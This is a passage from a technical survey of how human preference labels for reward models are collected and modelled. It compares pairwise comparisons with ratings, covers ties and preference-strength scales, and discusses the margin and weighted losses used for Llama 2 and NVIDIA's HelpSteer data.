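| The AI-written notes as well | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The notes, search engines and AI tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The three groups of pairs weren't perfectly matched, and reward models trained on them before the experiment differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain from human judgment alone is smaller than that, so it may not be real, but the gain from the full procedure is too large to dismiss.

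Liu and colleagues also relabeled the gold pairs by several methods and counted how often each reproduced the gold label. Language models alone matched it on 75% of objective pairs and 63% of subjective ones, and people without AI tools matched it on 81% and 76%. Combining the two reached 87% and 77%, a gain over unaided people of six points on objective pairs and one point on subjective ones. Adding retrieved gold examples to learn from raised the scores to 93% and 84%. However, people made the gold labels using AI-written guidelines and AI tools, so a method that uses the same guidance, or examples of its results, has an advantage on this test. The figures are therefore weaker evidence than they appear for giving factual pairs to people with tools and matters of taste to people alone. The 24% of subjective pairs on which unaided annotators departed from gold may include both oversights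 and differences in taste.

### Clarifying a judgment or replacing it

If an annotator prefers a response, then looks up a date in it, finds it wrong and changes their mind, the new label is a better record of what they want, because their standards are the same and they know more. The change is harder to interpret if they switch from a warm reply to a brief one after reading a note beside the pair describing a good reply to this message as brief and practical. They may have realized what the person who wrote the message needed, or they may have given up their own view to follow the guideline, but the dataset records this switch in the same way as the first.

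Liu and colleagues had annotators follow set criteria for each pair instead of giving their own preferences. They acknowledge that this may leave out minority tastes, though it makes the labels more consistent. One of their benchmarks offers some reassurance. It uses 16,000 choices made by visitors to a public website, who had never seen the Skywork guidelines. The team's earlier reward model on the same 8-billion-parameter base predicted 62.2% of those choices, and the new one predicted 77.3%. It is less clear how much the guidelines contributed to this improvement, since the new model also had vastly more data. An average over thousands of visitors would also barely change if the model became worse at predicting the choices of a small group with unusual tastes.

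Some guidance is meant to replace the annotator's judgment. OpenAI's rule about medical and legal advice, for example, is there to stop annotators from rewarding a confident wrong answer that they would personally enjoy. A label made under that rule records how well a response follows the company's policy. That suits a developer who wants the policy followed, but it is a mistake to later treat the label as evidence of what people like. In practice, policy and preference are hard to separate because annotators may adopt a policy of their own without any instructions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who believed their answers would train an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it the norms they thought it should have.

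A developer can measure how much a particular aid, such as a search result or guideline, changes annotators' verdicts. The simplest way, used by Schroeder and colleagues, is to give a random share of annotators the same items without the aid. A cheaper way is to ask each annotator for a verdict, then reveal the aid and let them revise their answer. If most revisions follow a fact that anyone could check, the aid is probably working as intended. If they follow a guideline about tone on messages where annotators had been evenly split, the developer has mainly learned that annotators follow instructions. Keeping both verdicts takes one more click per item and preserves the unaided preference for anyone who later needs it.

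## Comparing two responses or rating each alone

In most of the protocols described so far, annotators pick the better response. A developer could instead show them one response at a time and ask for a score. Two experiments tested both formats on the same responses, and their results differ on how much the choice of format matters.

### The two formats and their losses

In a comparison, the annotator sees a prompt $x$ and two responses, and answers "response 1", "response 2" or, if the protocol allows it, "equal". In a rating, the annotator sees the prompt and a single response $y$, and gives it a number $a$ on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 7. Ratings can be converted into comparisons afterwards. A response rated 5 beats one rated 4, and two responses rated 5 tie. Ratings can't be recovered from a comparison, because a win could mean 7 against 6 or 2 against 1.

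The two formats also feed different losses. Comparisons go into the logistic loss of the Bradley–Terry model, $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, which has no place for a tie. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, simply drop the ties. For ratings they use regression. They rescale each rating to a number $a'$ between 0 and 1 and train a reward model $f$ to minimize the squared error:

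$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rating}} = \big(\sigma(f(x,y)) - a'\big)^2$$

Suppose ratings from 1 to 7 are rescaled linearly to run from 0 to 1, so that a rating of 5 becomes 0.67. A reward model that gives the response a score of 0 predicts $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, and its loss is $(0.5-0.67)^2$, or about 0.03. The loss is zero when the score is $\ln 2$, about 0.69.

Unlike the logistic loss, regression gives the scores a fixed zero point. The reward model's scores can therefore show that both responses to a prompt are bad, or that a response to one prompt is better than a response to another. The model also learns from tied pairs, since two responses rated 6 are both useful training examples.

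### Why developers usually prefer comparisons

The usual argument for comparisons is that people judge relative quality more consistently than absolute quality. To rate a response, an annotator needs a standard for what counts as a 5 and has to apply it consistently. If one annotator rates everything a point higher than their colleagues do, their comparisons aren't affected, but the regression loss treats their 6 and a colleague's 5 as a difference in quality even if the responses are equally good. Good responses can also cluster at the top of the scale, where ratings no longer distinguish them.

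In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) list these weaknesses of rating responses alone, but they also list a drawback of comparisons, the effort of keeping two texts in mind at once. Most of the published findings they review favor comparisons, and they know of only one paper that argues the opposite, by Wang and Shah (2019).

*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) found that ratings converted into comparisons were often noisier than comparisons people made directly. Its seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, had people judge things such as the areas of circles, the ages of people in photographs, the pitch of piano notes and the quality of advertising tag-lines. The results contradict an assumption behind the argument that ratings must contain at least as much information as comparisons because ratings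 can be converted into comparisons but not the reverse. That argument assumes a converted rating is no noisier than a direct comparison. A single comparison still carries less information than a single rating, so its noise has to be low enough to compensate. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), estimates from comparisons were more accurate only when the comparisons had sufficiently low noise.

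*Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) introduces a statistical test for whether two sets of comparisons come from the same distribution, without assuming Bradley–Terry or any similar model. The test detected a difference between direct comparisons and comparisons derived from ratings, which suggests that people don't compare two things by rating each and subtracting.

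However, the quality of most model responses has no true value for either format to recover, unlike the area of a circle or the age of a person in a photograph. The experiments on text therefore deserve more weight here.

### Different people in each format

Bansal and colleagues took pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small model of the time, and recruited 26 people on Mechanical Turk. Thirteen of them compared 500 pairs. The other thirteen rated the 1,000 responses in those pairs from 1 to 7, one at a time. Four people judged each item, and the main analysis combined the answers of three of them. The team then converted the ratings and checked how often they gave the same verdict as the comparisons:

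| | Ratings: equal | Ratings: response 1 | Ratings: response 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison: equal | 13.3% | 8.2% | 9.3% | 30.9% |
| Comparison: response 1 | 12.4% | 13.1% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| Comparison: response 2 | 15.1% | 7.8% | 14.2% | 37.1% |
| Total | 40.8% | 29.1% | 30.0% | |

The verdicts match in the three cells on the diagonal, which add up to only 40.6% of cases. In another 45.0%, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, which accounts for about three quarters of all mismatches. The two formats picked opposite winners in 7.8% + 6.4% = 14.2% of cases, or about a third of the 41.5% in which both picked a winner.

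If the two formats' results were independent, they would still agree on 0.408 × 0.309 + 0.291 × 0.320 + 0.300 × 0.371 ≈ 0.33 of the pairs. Kappa is therefore (0.406 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.11, which is barely better than chance. Kappa rises to about 0.32 among the pairs where both formats gave a winner.

Some of the ties come from the procedure. About 80% of the ratings were above 4, and people gave a large share of responses a perfect 7, so two different responses could easily get the same number. The comparison screen offered an "Equally Good/Bad" option, but with advice to use it sparingly. When the team measured agreement between raters, it averaged three ratings and rounded to the nearest whole number. If it did the same here, averages of 4.67 and 5.33 would both have become 5.

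The table also needs a baseline, because people disagree even when they use the same format. Bansal and colleagues report that one annotator making comparisons matched the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, under a rule that gives half a point when only one side says "equal". Applying that rule to the table gives 40.6 + 45.0/2 = 63.1%. By this measure, changing the format altered the verdict no more than asking another annotator did. The baseline is a little too low, because one annotator is noisier than a panel of three, and two panels using the same format would probably have agreed more often. The experiment had no second panel, so it can't show how much of the inconsistency is due to the format.

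The two formats seem to pick opposite winners more often when the responses are close in quality and a small change of emphasis can change which one wins. The average gap between the two responses' ratings was 1.58 points when the formats picked the same winner and 1.28 points when they picked opposite winners. Annotators also disagreed with one another more on the pairs with opposite winners. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) reports that AI judges' inconsistent comparisons are also mostly between texts of similar quality.

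A few reversals look like more than noise. The team asked new groups of annotators to explain their answers. One prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question about two people, built around the word "peeling", with strict rules about length and how often each name could appear. Both responses broke the rules. Two of three people comparing them preferred the longer one, and one of them called the shorter one "kind of boring". The raters gave the shorter one 4, 4 and 5, and the longer one 2, 1 and 2, listing the rules it broke. People who saw one response seem to have checked it against the instructions, while people who saw two seem to have looked for differences between them. (Psychologists have found a related effect with gambles, where people may choose one bet yet put a higher price on the other.) This is only one example, and the paper's abstract describes the opposite pattern, with raters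 favoring density and comparers favoring accuracy, so it doesn't support a general rule about which qualities people favor in each format.

Bansal and colleagues also tried a hybrid in which the judge sees both responses but rates each from 1 to 7. When both sets of ratings were converted to winners and ties, the hybrid ratings disagreed with the separate ones in 58% of 500 cases. Both methods use the numerical scale, so the disagreement suggests that seeing the other response changes the ratings, perhaps by drawing attention to different qualities. But ratings of close pairs might also just be unstable, and nobody repeated the separate ratings to check their consistency.

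### The same people in both formats

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had the same people use both formats, which kept differences between annotators from being confused with differences between formats. They took 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's comparison data, half from the helpfulness part and half from the harmlessness part. The 33 annotators were students on a graduate computer science course who received an hour of interactive training. They were asked to judge "quality", which the instructions deliberately left undefined. Each student rated responses from 1 to 5. On a separate occasion, with the items reshuffled, they chose between the same responses and said whether the better one was a little or much better. Two students judged each item.

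If comparing is easier than rating, two students should agree more often when they compare. They hardly did:

| | Converted ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 54% | 59% |
| Same verdict, or at least one "no preference" | 86% | 81% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Comparisons score higher in the first row and lower in the second, and both formats score exactly 70% if one-sided ties get half a point. On the full scores, which count how much better a response is, ratings do slightly better, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 against 0.43. (Weighted kappa penalizes a near miss less than an opposite verdict.) Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude they have no evidence that comparisons are easier or less ambiguous.

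A student's ratings gave the same verdict as the same student's comparisons 60% of the time and were at least compatible with them 88% of the time. The remaining 12% were reversals. The weighted kappa was 0.50.

On the full data, this agreement is stronger than the agreement within either format (0.50 against 0.38 and 0.40), although the two researchers describe it as weaker. It becomes weaker only after they discard the items on which two students differed by 3 points or more, which raises kappa above 0.6 within each format and to 0.56 across formats. Discarding items people disagreed about is bound to raise their agreement, so the unfiltered numbers are the better guide. In those numbers, students agreed somewhat more with their own labels in the other format than with another student's labels in the same format.

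They called an item ambiguous when two students' scores differed by at least 3 points. About 10% of single responses were ambiguous under rating, and 13% of pairs were ambiguous under comparison. Most surprisingly, the overlap between the ambiguous items in the two formats was only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which suggests that an item's difficulty depends partly on the format.

That is still about twice what chance would produce for two sets of these sizes. With only two students per item, a single careless answer can make an easy item look ambiguous. Repeating the same format might also have produced a different set of ambiguous items.

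### Why the two studies differ

| | Bansal and colleagues | Dsouza and Kovatchev |
|---|---|---|
| Who used the formats | 13 people for each | The same 33 people |
| Preparation | Solved examples and a qualification test | One hour of interactive training |
| Rating scale | 1 to 7 | 1 to 5 |
| Whose verdicts the study matched | Combined answers of three people | Each person's own |
| Same verdict in both formats | 40.6% | 60% |
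| Tie in one format only | 45.0% | 28% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 12% |

The share of pairs with opposite winners in the two formats is nearly the same in both studies, which differ mainly in their ties. The Mechanical Turk data still look worse because fewer of those pairs had a winner in both formats. Of the pairs that did, a third were reversals, compared with between 17% and 23% among the students (the exact figure depends on how often a student gave a tie in both formats). With weights like the students', kappa for the Mechanical Turk data is about 0.2 instead of 0.11, still well below 0.50.

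How people used the scale probably mattered more than its length. The students spread their ratings fairly evenly, while the Mechanical Turk workers bunched theirs near the top. The responses the workers rated may also have been more alike, because all of their pairs came from a single small model. Scale length is an unlikely explanation because a 5-point scale should produce more ties than a 7-point one, yet the students had fewer one-sided ties.

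Using different people in each format must account for part of the gap too. In the first study, a mismatch can mean that the format changed someone's judgment or that the two groups had different tastes. The students may have remembered some of their earlier answers, which would make the formats look more consistent than they are. Training may also have helped. Neither study varied these factors separately, so we can't tell how much each contributes.

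The students' result is the better estimate of how a change of format affects a trained person's answers. Reversals in 12% of pairs still affect a lot of training data, so the result doesn't show that the format is harmless. But it does give developers less reason to expect that switching from ratings to comparisons will by itself produce cleaner labels.

### Evaluation that favors its own format

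Developers mainly need to know whether the format changes the finished model. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca responses to each of 553 new instructions. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, supplied the training labels, 24,600 ratings and 46,500 comparisons, which would have been too expensive to collect from people. Human annotators only evaluated the results. They judged the chosen responses against those of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, once by comparing and once by rating.

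When people evaluated responses by comparing them, ordinary Alpaca responses won 33.9% of the time. Using a reward model to choose the responses raised this to 39.2% if the model was trained on ratings and 45.1% if it was trained on comparisons. When people evaluated by rating instead, the gains were 5.0 points for the rating-trained model and 4.3 for the comparison-trained one. Comparisons would therefore seem to be much better training data only to a developer who also evaluated by comparison.

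The team repeated the experiment in several ways, with GPT-3.5 as the evaluator. The table shows the comparison-trained model's win rate minus the rating-trained model's, in percentage points.

| Experiment | Evaluator | Evaluated by comparison | Evaluated by rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 64 | People | +5.9 | −0.7 |
| Best of 64, with a different type of reward model | GPT-3.5 | +3.4 | −5.7 |
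| The same, with ratings converted to comparisons before training | GPT-3.5 | +2.3 | −4.0 |
| Language model fine-tuned on the chosen responses | GPT-3.5 | +1.3 | −1.0 |

Every row has the same pattern. Both reward models in the third row used the logistic loss, so the difference must come from something in the labels rather than the loss.

The human evidence is weaker than the pattern suggests. With 553 instructions, each win rate has a margin of error of up to about 4 points, so a lead of 0.7 points could easily be chance. People clearly favored the comparison-trained model when they compared responses, but they did not clearly favor the rating-trained model when they rated them. The larger effects in the rating column come from experiments where GPT-3.5 both supplied the training labels and graded the results. A reward model that had learned GPT-3.5's rating tendencies would do well when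 GPT-3.5 rates. It is not yet known whether the same happens when people supply the labels, or with newer models, since Alpaca and GPT-3.5 are outdated.

### What AI judges do in each format

Work on this question from 2025 and 2026 has mostly used AI judges instead of people, so it doesn't replicate the human results, but it does make clearer what each format is good at.

A judge's scores can still contradict its direct comparisons. *TrustJudge* (2025) uses the term score-comparison inconsistency for cases where a lower-scoring response beats a higher-scoring one when the judge compares them directly. Ties are also a large part of the problem. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), AI judges often gave the preferred responses more than 8 out of 10 and the rejected ones only slightly less. At least one in five ratings also differed from the judge's most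 frequent score for the same response.

Such coarse scores make it harder to pick the best response in best-of-n. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports that GPT-5 used only about 20 different values when scoring responses from 0 to 100. Two responses got identical scores 67% of the time, and among four candidates the top one was nearly always tied with another. When GPT-5 compared the same pairs directly, it almost always picked a winner, and its choices contained useful information that the scores didn't show. For AI judges of images, *GenArena* (2026) finds that rankings built from comparisons have a correlation of 0.86 with a public leaderboard based on people's votes, while rankings built from separate scores have a correlation of only 0.36.

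However, irrelevant differences between responses can sway AI judges more when they compare than when they score. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues had a model rewrite the losing response in each pair in a more assertive, wordier or more flattering style, then asked AI judges again. The judges changed their preference in about 35% of cases when comparing and about 9% when scoring. In another test, the judges were supposed to consider only whether the responses followed the formatting instructions, and both responses followed all of them. The scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases, depending on the judge, but when comparing, the judges declared a tie in at most 7%. *The Comparative Trap* (2024) also concludes that comparing amplifies an AI judge's biases.

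Both sets of results occur because putting two responses side by side magnifies any difference between them. This improves the label when it reveals a difference in quality that a coarse scale would miss, but makes the label worse when the responses differ only in style. Scores appear robust partly because the scale is coarse, since a judge that gives nearly every response the same score will seldom change its preference. The four judges in the style experiments were open models from 2024, and people may react to style differently. Still, the trade-off suggests that developers should expect more from comparisons when the responses differ in substance.

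### Comparing responses to different prompts

Unlike ordinary comparisons, ratings put responses to different prompts on one scale. *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues, 2024) tried to get this advantage from comparisons by asking which of two responses better answers *its own* prompt.

In one of the paper's examples, someone's dog is scratching but has no fleas. A suggestion to see the vet was preferred to a suggestion that the dog's skin may be dry and a bath would help. In another, someone asks for chili recipes, and a reply asking what kind they want was preferred to one claiming to know nothing about cooking. The ordinary labels show only that the bath suggestion and the reply claiming no cooking knowledge were rejected. When asked to compare these two rejected replies, annotators preferred the bath suggestion, since it at least answers the question.

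Annotators can often choose between responses to different prompts. When both responses had won their original comparisons, or both had lost, 71% of the cross-prompt comparisons produced a winner. When one had won and the other had lost, the earlier winner did not win 48% of the time. Both results can be right, because a response can win its original comparison just by being better than a terrible one. For Reddit summaries, two annotators agreed on 62% of cross-prompt comparisons and 69% of comparisons between summaries of the same post. For requests for help, they agreed on 69% of cross-prompt comparisons and 70% of same-prompt ones. Comparisons get harder when the prompts have little in common, and the researchers doubt that anyone could sensibly compare a recipe for fried rice with a response to someone who wants to steal a neighbor's wifi.

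To train on this data they extended DPO into *joint preference optimization* (JPO). DPO uses the probability of a response given its prompt, and JPO uses the probability of the prompt and the response together:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{JPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(x_w,y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_w,y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(x_l,y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_l,y_l)}\right)$$

Here $(x_w,y_w)$ is the preferred prompt and response, and $(x_l,y_l)$ the other. Since $\pi(x,y)=\pi(x)\,\pi(y\mid x)$, each logarithm splits into the term DPO uses and an extra term for the prompt:

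$$\log\frac{\pi(x,y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x,y)} = \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}$$

JPO reduces to DPO when the two prompts are the same, because the extra terms cancel. If the prompts differ, the terms remain, so training also changes how likely the model is to write the prompts themselves. This is an odd side effect, since an assistant doesn't choose its prompts. The extra terms also aren't quite what Bradley–Terry would imply. In the derivation of DPO, the reward contains a different prompt-dependent term, which also cancels when the prompts are the same, and JPO replaces that term with its own.

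On Mistral-7B, an open model from 2023, JPO beat DPO by 5.2 points of win rate on summaries and 3.3 points on requests for help. JPO trained on about twice as many comparisons as DPO, because it used cross-prompt comparisons as well as ordinary ones. When both used the same number, JPO still led by 4.2 points on summaries. But GPT-3.5 both labeled the training data and judged the results, so the experiment doesn't show that people would prefer JPO's responses.

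### Collecting both

A developer can also collect ratings and comparisons of the same responses, as NVIDIA did for its HelpSteer2-Preference dataset. Fageot and colleagues propose a way to learn one set of scores from the two. They treat a rating as a comparison with an imaginary response of neutral quality, whose score $\theta_0$ the model learns along with the others. For a simple thumbs-up or thumbs-down, up to a rescaling of the scores, this amounts to

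$$P(\text{thumbs-up}) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - \theta_0\big)$$

which is the Bradley–Terry formula with $\theta_0$ in place of a rival's score. Ratings on longer scales use a generalized version.

In simulations with a fixed budget, combining ratings with comparisons beat either format alone when accurate scores for the best items mattered most and the comparisons concentrated on those items. Cheap ratings roughly sort the items, and more expensive comparisons separate the top items that would otherwise tie. Accurate scores at the top also matter in best-of-n, which uses only the response with the highest score.

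The simulated ratings and comparisons came from the same hidden scores, though, and real people's ratings and comparisons may not. When Dsouza and Kovatchev pooled their students' ratings and comparisons as four labels of the same thing, overall agreement rose only from 0.44 to 0.45 on a measure similar to kappa. On the pairs that had been ambiguous, the extra labels moved agreement from strongly negative to roughly zero, which still left those pairs without a clear winner. If the two formats partly measure different things, a developer who merges them has to decide which one the model should learn from when they conflict.

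## Recording ties and the strength of a preference

Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a carpet. In one pair of responses, both describe the same sensible method, but one has a typo. In another pair, one response describes the method and the other recommends mixing bleach with ammonia, which gives off a toxic gas. A plain comparison records both choices the same way.

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that the strength of a preference matters when a model has to weigh risks. For example, a cautious style of answer might always score 0, while a bold style scores 1 nine times out of ten and fails the tenth time. If a failure scores −1, the bold style averages 0.8 and is better. If a failure scores −10, it averages −0.1 and the cautious style is better. People would rank the three outcomes in the same order in both cases, so you can't tell from rankings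 alone which style is better. Strength also helps predict preferences for pairs nobody has judged. If people strongly prefer A to C but only slightly prefer A to B, they probably prefer B to C.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun and Shen, 2024) argues that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order. That is enough for best-of-n, which keeps the top response however far ahead it is. The size of the lead matters more in PPO, because the ideal model under the penalized objective scales the old probability of a response with score $r$ in proportion to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. With $\beta$ at 0.5, a 1-point lead over another response multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 7, and a 2-point lead multiplies it by about 55.

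### What Bradley–Terry can infer from bare choices

The Bradley–Terry model infers the gap between two scores from how often people choose each response, so it can't measure the strength of a preference when the choices are unanimous. If one annotator compares A and B once and picks A, the loss is 0.31 at a gap of 1, 0.05 at a gap of 3 and 0.007 at a gap of 5. The loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. The same is true after ten unanimous choices, and the best fit becomes finite only when somebody picks B.

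Repeated choices can also reveal the strength of a preference indirectly. In the form of the model that Lambert starts from, each response has a positive strength $p = e^r$, and A beats B with probability $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$. The odds of A beating C are then the odds of A beating B times the odds of B beating C. If A beats B in 7 of 10 comparisons and B beats C in 8 of 10, the odds of A beating C are $7/3 \times 8/2$, or about 9 to 1. The model predicts that about 90% of people would pick A over C, though nobody has compared them. Most pairs of model responses get only one judgment or a few, so a reward model has to pool evidence from pairs that resemble each other.

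Even with unlimited repetition, a trivial preference that nearly everyone shares, such as avoiding the typo in the carpet response, can produce a large gap. But if half of a group strongly wants a religious letter of condolence and the other half strongly wants a secular one, the gap is zero, the same as for two letters that nobody can tell apart.

### Asking for strength directly

A developer can instead ask annotators how much better the winner is. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, calls graded scales the most common technique for collecting preferences. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta had annotators pick a winner and then rate it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure". NVIDIA's scale, described in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), has three levels in favor of each response (slightly better, better, much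 better) and no neutral option.

| Format | Example | What it records | Typical misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | The 2020 summarization comparisons | Direction | Guesses on close pairs look like real preferences |
| Choice with a tie | Arena, a public site for comparing models | Direction or a tie | People press "tie" to avoid a hard decision |
| Scale with an odd number of points | Llama 2's evaluations, with "About the same" in the middle of seven points | Direction, strength and ties | The midpoint becomes the escape, and some people avoid the ends |
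| Scale with an even number of points | Anthropic's eight points, NVIDIA's six | Direction and strength | Undecided people move to the mildest levels |
| Slider from 0 to 100 | The PRISM dataset | A fine-grained score for each response | Each person uses a different part of the range |

Few experiments have measured these habits on model responses, so the last column is based largely on general experience with surveys. The many ties in Bansal and colleagues' comparisons are consistent with it.

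NVIDIA left out the tie option so that annotators would have to choose and would look harder for small differences. They could still mark both responses as invalid, as when two responses to a question about the time in Singapore were both wrong by several hours. But combining the annotators' ratings produced ties anyway. Three to five people rated each pair on a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero, and the team averaged the three most similar ratings and rounded the result. It discarded the 10% of pairs on which those three ratings spanned more than two points. Of the rest, 22% rounded to zero, and the team left them out of training too.

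When three answers span at most two points, their average rounds to zero only if all three people chose "slightly better", two for one response and one for the other. A simple majority vote would have given these pairs a winner. Tastes may well differ on these pairs, so discarding them makes the annotators look more unanimous than they were. Weighted kappa was 0.489 on the raw answers and 0.878 after all the discards.

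The meaning of a strength label also depends on the instructions. NVIDIA's guidelines reserve "slightly better" for minor differences and matters of personal taste, and rule it out if the responses differ in correctness or in how well they follow instructions. "Much better" applies when, for example, one answer is correct and the other is wrong, or when the responses differ greatly in readability. In one of the guidelines' examples, the prompt asks for a list marked with lower-case letters, and one response is rated "much better" than another that uses capitals and gets some facts wrong. An annotator who is deeply moved by one of two competent poems should presumably still choose "slightly better", because the label depends on the kind of difference between the responses and not on how strongly the annotator feels about it.

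Groups of annotators can also use the same scale differently. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) kept NVIDIA's six levels for a larger dataset. The combined answers had two peaks, near "better" on each side, in the general, science and coding parts, but a single peak near zero in the multilingual part. A different vendor supplied the multilingual annotators, and the team suspects that the vendor for the other parts trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to give stronger verdicts. The team also suggests that the multilingual prompts were easier because they came from an older collection of ChatGPT conversations.

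Neither explanation fits on its own. The first vendor also labeled HelpSteer2-Preference, where the labels peaked near zero. The coding prompts came from the same older collection as the multilingual ones, but their labels had two peaks. Vendors may change how they train annotators over time, and some kinds of task may produce larger differences between responses. The distribution of labels alone can't show whether the responses differed more in quality or annotators were more willing to choose strong ratings.

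Sliders make annotators' scoring habits more visible. One annotator may score nearly everything between 40 and 60, and another between 10 and 90. A common remedy is to subtract each annotator's average score and divide by the spread of their scores, which makes the two sets more comparable. But this assumes that the annotators saw responses of similar quality. If one of them happened to get a batch of terrible responses, the adjustment would raise their low scores even though those scores were justified.

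### Putting ties and strength into the loss

The simplest approach is to throw away the extra information. Anthropic collected answers on its eight-point scale and then, as Lambert notes, reduced them to a winner and a loser for training. Developers commonly drop ties as well.

A developer who wants to keep ties can give them a probability of their own. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) applies a generalized Bradley–Terry model to reward learning. In the standard generalization, from the 1960s, a threshold $\tau$ controls how readily people call a tie. With $\Delta = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$,

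$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma(\Delta - \tau), \qquad P(y_2 \succ y_1) = \sigma(-\Delta - \tau)$$

and the remaining probability goes to the tie. Take the two summaries of the beach post, which a half-trained reward model scored 0.8 apart, and set $\tau$ to 0.5. The model then gives the fuller summary a 57% chance of winning, the plainer one 21% and a tie 21%. If the annotator does call a tie, the loss is $-\ln 0.21$, or about 1.55. It would be 1.41 if the two scores were equal, so training on the tie pulls the scores together. That is the right lesson from a real tie and the wrong one from an annotator who wanted to finish early. The experiments in the paper showed benefits, but it had no human-labeled data with ties to test them on.

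For strength, Meta put a margin $m$ inside the logistic function, and Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA put it outside as a weight:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{margin}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta - m), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{weighted}} = -m\log\sigma(\Delta)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the preferred response's score minus the other's. On NVIDIA's scale, $m$ is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". If an annotator prefers the fuller summary, and the reward model again scores it 0.8 higher, the losses are:

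| | Slightly better ($m=1$) | Much better ($m=3$) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Margin | 0.80 | 2.31 |
| Weighted | 0.37 | 1.11 |

The size of the gradient shows more clearly how the methods differ. For the "much better" label, the two methods have nearly the same gradient, 0.90 with the margin and 0.93 with the weight. The margin keeps pushing scores apart after they are in the right order. Once the reward model scores the preferred summary 3 points higher, the gradient is still 0.50 with the margin but only 0.14 with the weight. The weight concentrates training on mistakes. If the model scores the preferred summary 3 points lower, the gradient is 2.86 with the weight and 1.00 with the margin.

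Weighting has the same effect as repeating each pair $m$ times, so a few strong preferences can outweigh a larger number of weak ones. Suppose a reward model is trained on ten similar pairs of responses, and annotators rate the concise response slightly better in six and the detailed one much better in four. Unweighted training favors concision six to four, but weighting changes this to twelve to six in favor of detail. This is sensible if the labels record how much each choice matters to people. Under NVIDIA's guidelines, it also gives matters of taste about a third of the weight of factual errors.

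### Llama 2's margins

Meta tested two sets of margins on its helpfulness data. The small margins were 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 for the four levels, and the large ones were 3, 2, 1 and 0. The table shows how often the reward model picked the response that annotators had preferred in held-out comparisons, in percent:

| | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | Average |
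|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Small margin | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| Large margin | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

The average gain is half a point or less, and most of it comes from the pairs that people found easiest to separate. *Llama 2* argues that accuracy on these pairs matters most for improving the model. The margins also split the reward model's scores into two clusters, one high and one low, and larger margins made the split worse. One would expect this from a loss that keeps widening the score gap between correctly ranked responses. The split is a concern because PPO can be sensitive to how rewards are distributed.

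As Meta's models improved, annotators chose "negligibly better / unsure" more often. The scale therefore gives less information once the remaining differences are subtle, and developers may need harder prompts or more varied responses to keep collecting strong preferences.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same responses

NVIDIA's data allowed a direct test of whether ratings or comparisons make better training data. Earlier tests often used different prompts for the two, or derived one kind of label from the other. For this dataset, annotators saw a prompt and two responses, rated each on five attributes, including helpfulness and correctness, and then recorded which they preferred and by how much. Wang and colleagues trained reward models from the same open model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and scored them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of responses in which the better one is known.

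| Training data | Loss | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings, five attributes | Regression | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 | 92.4 |
| Ratings, helpfulness only | Regression | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 | 93.0 |
| Comparisons | Plain | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 | 91.5 |
| Comparisons | Margin | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 | 91.5 |
| Comparisons | Weighted | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 | 92.7 |
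| Helpfulness ratings, then comparisons | Plain | 98.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then comparisons | Margin | 98.3 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 | 93.0 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then comparisons | Weighted | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 | 93.7 |

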